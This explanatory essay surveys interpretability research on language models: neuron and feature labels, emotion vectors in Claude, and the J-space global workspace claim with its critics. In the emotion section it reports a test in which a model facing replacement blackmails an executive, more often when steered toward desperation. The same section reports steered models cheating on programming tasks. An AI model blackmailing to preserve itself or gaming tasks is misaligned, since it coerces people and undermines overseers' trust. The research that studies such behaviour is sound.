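The objection doesn't extend to the experiments on Claude, which used a related kind of dictionary. Nothing would make a network with random weights treat "small" and "petit" alike, and it can't name the capital of Texas, so a swap can't predictably change its answer. Random networks are still a useful control, because if a feature in a trained model only detects a particular word, a researcher can often find one just like it in an untrained network.

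Labels can also misdescribe what a feature responds to. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most, but weaker activations are much more common. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a CLIP neuron that responds to part of Africa. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, while moderate ones had more to do with people's ethnicity. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would have thought the neuron represented a place.

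Their method also has a gap, which they acknowledge. It measures how often the concept is present when the neuron is strongly active, but not how often the concept appears without activating the neuron. For example, a neuron that responds only to Trump could still miss most pictures of him.

An accurate label doesn't show that a feature affects what the model does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report early results suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering the feature will change the model's behaviour. This fits the distinction between the first two meanings and the third, since a label describes what activates a feature and inference depends on what the feature affects.

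### Neurons or directions?

Researchers also disagree about where in a network to look for a concept. CLIP can often identify a photograph as being from San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated pattern. CLIP also has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises.

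Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, so a researcher can trace a language model's behaviour to a small number of neurons without training a dictionary. Researchers train dictionaries because the standard view has been that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In their experiments, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In problems like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons linked a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

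Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had worked on the CLIP study and drew the brain comparison that framed it. He now argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

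Neurons with one clear job would make the first two tests easier, because researchers could examine what a neuron responds to without first training a dictionary that might create misleading features. But such neurons wouldn't show that each concept has its own neuron. Arora and colleagues needed sets of neurons for each step from city to capital, just as Lindsey and colleagues needed groups of features. Both teams found an intermediate step they could change, even though they used different units, so the step is less likely to be an artefact of either method.

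### What a representation of desperation does

Emotion concepts are a harder case. Someone who has the concept of desperation can think about it without being desperate, but the word also names a state that changes how people act. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how representations of emotions affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

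They had the model write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all of them. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the vector for desperation is

$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \bar h_{\text{desperate}} - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e} \bar h_e .$$

They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

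The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams changes only one digit, but it increases activity along the "terrified" vector in later layers. This is good evidence for the first meaning and, within text, for the second.

The researchers then steered the model in a test where it plays an office assistant called Alex. Alex learns from company emails that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model used blackmail. Each intervention added or subtracted a vector 5 per cent of the typical size of the residual stream.

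| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised that the scenario was a test.

Steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Across the range of steering strengths, the cheating rate rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. In one example, the steered model cheated, but its writing showed no sign of desperation.

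General disruption is unlikely to explain the blackmail results, since steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. The model also seems to use the "desperate" direction without steering. Prompts that led to more blackmail activated it more strongly, and steering away from it eliminated blackmail in this scenario. Steering away from a direction differs slightly from removing the representation, because subtracting a vector can push activity below its normal level.

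So the model has a representation of desperation that affects what it does. This goes beyond responding to desperate characters in stories, but it isn't yet inference in the sense of the Dallas experiment. A direction could make a model more reckless without helping it work out, for example, that a desperate seller will accept a low price. To test this, researchers could replace the "desperate" direction with the "calm" direction only at the words that describe the seller, then ask the model what price the seller would take.

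In another experiment, which comes closer to this, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and steered it only at the words describing half of the activities. They rated each activity from the model's choices, much as chess players are rated from their games. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The model therefore seems to use the emotion when judging the particular activity the researchers attached it to.

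There is also some evidence of free combination. The researchers wrote scenarios in which two people feel different emotions. When the text referred to either person again, that person's emotion became active in later layers. This requires keeping track of who feels what, which a simple sum of concepts couldn't do. But the researchers measured this with probes and didn't swap the emotions to see whether the model's conclusions about the two people changed.

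The same vectors apply to the user, to fictional characters and to the assistant that Claude plays, so activity along the "desperate" vector doesn't by itself show that the assistant is desperate. The researchers also didn't find a lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model might still keep track of an emotion by using attention to retrieve it from earlier text, which would be a different mechanism with some of the same effects.

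The vectors are arranged much like human emotions. They vary mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, the dimensions psychologists often use for human emotions. Across 45 emotions, the correlations with people's ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. But Goh and colleagues had found roughly the same two dimensions in CLIP, which only matches pictures with captions and doesn't choose how to act. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that even simple word vectors would show something similar. The human-like arrangement is therefore weak evidence that emotions have the same function in Claude as in people, and the steering experiments are much better evidence of what they do.

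The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* reverses the comparison and suggests that studying Claude could help explain what emotions do for people. It is fair to use the analogy to generate hypotheses this way, provided researchers then test them in people. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" and say that the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

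## The global workspace claim

When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with one of California, the model named a different capital. This could happen even if only one mechanism in the model used that representation. In July 2026, an Anthropic team made a much broader claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, control and use for many purposes, while most of its processing doesn't involve them. The team compares this set to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain.

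### Four predictions from neuroscience

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version in which neurons with long fibres, most common in frontal, parietal and temporal areas, link specialised processors that otherwise work in isolation. Anthropic invited three commentaries on its paper, and in the first Dehaene and Naccache set out what the theory predicts:

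- Entry is selective. Most processing, such as keeping one's balance, never reaches the workspace, and people who are attending to something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.
- Capacity is small. While one item occupies the workspace, a second may have to wait for hundreds of milliseconds.
- The brain broadcasts whatever gets in, so any processor can use it.
- Entry is sudden. About 250 milliseconds after a noticeable stimulus, activity jumps to a sustained state across much of the brain, which the theory calls ignition. A weaker stimulus produces a local response that soon dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold does one or the other on different trials, so the responses fall into two groups.

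Among the theory's rivals, recurrent processing theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something only when later brain areas feed back to earlier ones, and higher-order theories hold that the brain must represent its own state. In the second commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, call the workspace picture of the brain contested and probably idealised. If the picture is wrong, finding a workspace in Claude wouldn't show that Claude works as a brain does. But the four predictions are definite enough to test on a model whether or not they are true of people.

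Few people expected a language model to pass a test for a global workspace. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers reported a common observation that standard language models didn't seem to have such a workspace.

### The Jacobian lens

Psychologists usually find out what has reached a person's workspace by asking them, so the Anthropic team looked for representations that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either next or later.

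Its method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small nudge. If one slightly changes the residual stream at one layer and token position, the change spreads up through the remaining layers and, through attention, to later positions. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number at the top of the model changes for a small change in each number at the starting point. The lens averages these matrices:

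$$J_\ell = \underset{s \,\le\, u}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and $z_u$ is the stream at the top of the model at position $u$, which is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation $h$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and treat the result as if it had come out of the top of the model:

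$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\right).$$

"Norm" is a rescaling, $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, giving a ranked list of words.

The method averages over many unrelated prompts because the effect of a nudge depends on the prompt. A nudge towards "spider" might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs and the score of "web" in a nursery rhyme. Averaging should largely cancel these particular effects and leave a general tendency to say "spider". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly, which works well only in later layers.

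Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Because there are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, some mixture of them could reproduce almost any activation. The team therefore allows only mixtures of a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space consists of what such mixtures can produce, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. Its contents are meaningful only in a band of layers, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up. (Barez and colleagues use "J-space" for the band of layers itself.)

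The lens is an approximation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is valid only close to the activation where it is computed, but the lens averages over many prompts and positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens tends to pick out words that are coming soon, and that it works much better when it uses only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions where the Jacobians are strongest. The lens also misses concepts with no single-token name, such as "prompt injection", which appears as two separate words. So a concept's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

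### Report, control and reasoning

The researchers tested five properties, starting with report. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the lens readout just before Claude answered "Soccer". The researchers then replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" inside the model, and Claude said "Rugby".

They made such swaps by putting the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, measuring how much of each the activation contains, and exchanging the two amounts:

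$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right).$$

The pseudoinverse of $V$, written $V^{\dagger}$, recovers the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If an activation contains 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", it contains 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby" after the swap, and everything outside those two directions stays the same.

The second property is control. The team told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-space. When Claude had to work out $3^2 - 2$ during the same copying task, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Concepts Claude was told to ignore appeared less often than concepts it was told to think about, but more often than concepts it was given no instruction about. People told not to think of a white bear show a similar effect.

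One prompt used to test the third property, internal reasoning, was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appears in the J-space before it answers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

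The "spider" vector might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would just insert the new answer. To check, the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes "8".

The swap also changed a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude was going to end the next line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made it write "the morning light" instead. Planning requires earlier words to suit the rhyme, and "coming" did change to "morning", but that is only the word immediately before the rhyme.

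These experiments don't show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. The team therefore derived a direction for each concept without using the lens, split each direction into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: predicted answer came top |
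|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the report experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning experiment. The result for report is unsurprising, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says. The result for reasoning is more informative, because if Claude had reasoned about spiders in a format unrelated to the word "spider", swapping the remainder would have changed the leg count more than swapping the J-space part did.

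### One representation, several uses

The fourth property is flexible reuse. The team gave Claude several sentences about France and made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in each. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), argues that the swap would have altered one answer at most if Claude stored several copies of the country, one for every type of question. That doesn't quite follow, because the researchers made the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, so one edit could have reached several copies at once. The experiment does show that any such copies share a format, which is most of what the claim about reuse needs.

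The swap was less reliable in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The swap tended to fail where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, so Claude may handle small numbers elsewhere, or in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

### What Claude does without the J-space

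The fifth property, selectivity, distinguishes the workspace claim from the simpler observation that models store intermediate results. If everything Claude did went through the J-space, the J-space would not be privileged.

The team showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so reading the J-space wouldn't have shown which tasks depended on it. The character count that Claude uses to break lines doesn't appear in the J-space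 at all unless a question requires it.

This result is hard to explain away. Damage to Claude's knowledge of Spanish would have spoiled its writing, and a swap that only made the word "French" more likely wouldn't have produced "Victor Hugo".

The team also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, it removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words Claude was about to say. Claude stayed fluent, and its scores on sentiment, grammar and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest ablation. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

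The team describes the tasks that survived ablation as automatic and the damaged ones as flexible. But it also suggests defining an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, and under that definition the prediction that automatic tasks survive couldn't fail. The results also don't fully fit the ordinary meaning of "automatic". Simple factual recall is supposed to be automatic, yet ablation worsened Claude's answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA.

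The tasks the model could still do well mostly involve choosing between options or copying words from a passage, whereas those it did worse on require it to come up with its own words. This difference fits the results about as well, since removing directions that promote words might be expected to hurt the second kind of task. But one comparison favours the team's interpretation. Claude's answers to arithmetic word problems suffered much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. It has to come up with its own words in both cases, but writing out its working leaves it less to keep track of internally.

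### Tests designed for people

Dehaene and Naccache call the paper a landmark, but they didn't treat the analogy as settled. They proposed that the Anthropic team adapt the tests psychologists use to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing in people, and the team added several while Dehaene and Naccache were still revising their commentary. The analogy is most useful when used this way, because each test could have produced evidence against it.

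For ignition, they asked for stimuli of graded strength. The team blended the input codes of two countries, $e_A$ and $e_B$, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit":

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers shifted smoothly from the pattern for one country to the pattern for the other. From about the layer where the J-space becomes meaningful, activity stayed close to the first country's pattern and then switched sharply to the second's. For the most ambiguous blends, which country's pattern appeared varied from sentence to sentence, as the theory predicts for a stimulus at the threshold.

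Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who works on theories of consciousness, gives a more mundane explanation in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He argues that a change was to be expected, because a model given an ambiguous input has to commit to an interpretation at some point. The team's data lend this some support, since the sharp switch also appears in the full activations, only somewhat less quickly than in the J-space. Running the blends through a small model that can't do two-step reasoning would help test this explanation. If that model switched in the same way, the switch would be poor evidence of a workspace.

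The second proposal was a dual task. Claude could hold two concepts at the same token position, but its performance on multi-step arithmetic fell, though only moderately, while it held another concept. Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether Claude's limits resemble those of people.

A third test comes from trace conditioning, in which a signal ends a second or two before the event it predicts. According to the theory, people can learn the connection across this gap only if they are conscious of the signal, because they have to keep the signal active. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of words in between. Whenever "violin" comes first, for example, "river" comes last. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at completing the sequence over longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

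The analogy is weaker here than it looks. A person has to maintain the signal, but one of Claude's attention heads can retrieve "violin" from earlier in the text when it is needed. Ablation may worsen performance because the heads depend on the J-space's format to find the word. Even if so, that isn't why the test works in people.

The last test compared naming something with avoiding it. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which together imply France. It then had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers ablated "France" in the later layers of the workspace band, Claude became less likely to say it under either instruction. When they ablated it in the earlier layers, Claude could name France about as well as before, but it said "France" roughly five times as often when told to name a different country.

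This is the best of the four results because general damage would have impaired naming too, and weakening "France" should have made the word easier to avoid. The obvious explanation is that Claude uses the early representation to identify what it must not say. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses a habitual response. The idea for the experiment came from that comparison, but the result would be equally good evidence about Claude if the prefrontal cortex did not suppress habitual responses.

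### How much fits, and for how long

The first estimates were that about 25 J-lens vectors are active in the J-space at once, compared with 3 or 4 items in most estimates of human working memory. This comparison can exaggerate the J-space's capacity, because several vectors can belong to one idea. For example, when Claude had read only the word "shark", its J-space already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

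The team therefore measured the J-space's capacity with lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were in the J-space at any point across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 on the list were soon present, even though Claude had read only the first few. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals were gone after one colour. This evidence suggests that the J-space holds a few ideas rather than 25 separate items.

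That brings the number closer to the human one, but the limit matters less for Claude, which has a separate J-space at every token position and can look up the earlier ones through attention. The lens is also unreliable for counting, because the model may be representing other concepts that have no single-token name.

Dehaene and Naccache list further differences. The brain's workspace should consist partly of specialised neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else. Claude also has no spontaneous activity, so it can't reproduce the patterns that distinguish a resting brain from one that is asleep or under anaesthetic. They also list the lack of recurrence, and transformers that loop offer a way to study how much it matters. Wang and Reid applied the lens to two such transformers. They note that the lens comes from the model's own computation and not from training a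 separate decoder, so researchers can learn something about the architecture even when the lens fails.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

"Claude has a global workspace" can mean more than one thing, and Butlin and colleagues separate three claims of increasing strength.

| Claim | What it requires | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report, control and flexible reasoning | Strong |
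| Privileged stream | These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms for getting in and having effects | Suggestive |
| Workspace as the theory describes it | The stream also links specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them | Not established |

The swaps and ablations support the first claim directly, but they don't show whether the representations form a single stream. One group might be accessible because it is useful for arithmetic and another because it is useful for stories, with little interaction between them. In a stream, the current contents would have to affect what enters next. The multi-step arithmetic is some evidence of this. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order. But nobody has yet explained how a representation gets into the J-space, and such an explanation would be the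 best evidence for or against a stream.

The evidence for broadcasting is that the rest of the model responds unusually strongly to J-lens vectors. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify them about ten times as much as random directions. Certain attention heads also seem to specialise in copying them from one token to another. In one experiment, researchers planted a concept in Claude's activations and asked it what it noticed. Claude reported the concept 54 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent after they disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads. Disabling random heads caused no such drop.

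Butlin and colleagues worry that the method produced part of this result. The lens selects directions for their influence on later output, and a direction with a large effect on the output is likely to have large effects on the layers in between. J-lens vectors could therefore seem widely broadcast even if each worked through a different route. The team's comparisons with random directions and with rotated copies of the vectors don't rule this out, because neither set was selected for influence. A fairer comparison would use directions that affect the output just as much on average but don't promote any particular word.

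The objection is weaker against the swaps. Selecting for influence might explain why changing "spider" has a large effect, but not why it replaces 8 with 6.

The third claim also needs modules, and the Anthropic team says it has no evidence of them. If there are none, it is unclear what broadcasting to all modules would mean. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (November 2026) proposes a causal protocol for verifying that a language model computes with a global workspace, so researchers are still working out what would count as a test.

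### The case without the brain

Neel Nanda, who leads research on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. Nanda finds the evidence for a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results persuasive, but has no strong opinion on whether this space is analogous to a global workspace.

Nanda had already suspected that such a space existed, for reasons that don't involve brains. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass, a model has to store 7 somewhere, and the residual stream connects one layer to the next. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before the text shows whether a question about sport will follow. If many parts of the model can produce "basketball" and many others can use it, a single shared format is efficient, like a standard interface in software. The format may end up close to the word itself because the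 model often has to output that word.

Nanda's argument predicts the swaps and the reuse as well as global workspace theory does, so those results are weak evidence for the theory over a plain engineering explanation. The small capacity, the sudden commitment to one interpretation and the difference between naming and avoiding are better evidence for the analogy because Nanda's argument doesn't require them, but they are also among the less developed results.

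The team derived one prediction from its account. If Claude reasons with representations of things it could say, training it on what it would say if someone interrupted should change how it reasons when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to answer requests for ethical reflection, then tested it without any such request in situations where an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but the same ablation had no effect on the model without this training. Nanda likes the experiment but thinks several other theories could have suggested it.

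Nanda and two colleagues also repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with mixed results.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Intermediate words in translation | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
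| Arithmetic and rhyme | Didn't replicate |

The result for two-step questions matters most, and it is what one would expect if "Paris" were roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, so that changing "France" also changes "Paris" without any intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that the failures on arithmetic and rhyme may come from a weaker model or mistakes in the replication. Until someone tries harder questions on a stronger open model, the evidence that the J-space carries reasoning comes mainly from Claude.

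The replication also found that single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one that means "what does it mean", appeared in Qwen's J-space when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering away from these tokens made the model miss puns more often, though ablating them had little effect. If the finding holds up, the J-space may sometimes represent the question the model is processing as well as the concepts it is using.

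The team defined the J-space by what the model is disposed to report, and then found that the J-space's contents are reportable, reasoned with and widely used. Hoel's main objection is that reportability brings most of these properties with it, which would make the theory trivial. He adds that much of the same structure appears with the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model is disposed to report.

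This is a good objection to using the J-space as a measure of consciousness, but what Claude reports can differ from what it uses. Claude uses the language of a passage to continue it without relying on the J-space, and it says it adds 36 and 59 by a method it didn't use. So experiments were needed to show that the reportable representations also carry the reasoning about spiders.

Hoel has a stronger case about the layers. The Anthropic paper divides Sonnet 4.5 into three blocks, with the workspace in the middle, but it calls its criterion for the upper boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and says that the transitions are more gradual in some models. Hoel cites another researcher's early analysis, which found no sharp three-part division in a range of open models, and Nanda's replication found two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet 4.5 has one. A model can reuse representations without having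 distinct blocks of layers, but the three-part structure shouldn't count as a general likeness between language models and brains.

### Access and experience

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state. The experiments on Claude concern access consciousness. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the Anthropic team's paper, but the team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results don't show whether it does. Butlin and colleagues argue that the question stays open even if Claude has a workspace, because global workspace theory grew out of comparisons between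 conscious and unconscious states in people. It can therefore leave out anything that both states share, such as living cells or a body, and experience might depend on one of those. They think the findings should make people modestly more inclined to believe that language models have experiences, but still highly uncertain. Dehaene and Naccache reject Block's distinction. In their view, being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace, and the feeling that something is left over will fade as scientists explain how the workspace operates. Claude's own descriptions can't show whether it has experiences. Ablating part of the J-space made its accounts of its inner life flat and mechanical, but it did the same to its accounts of what an imagined person feels on opening a letter.
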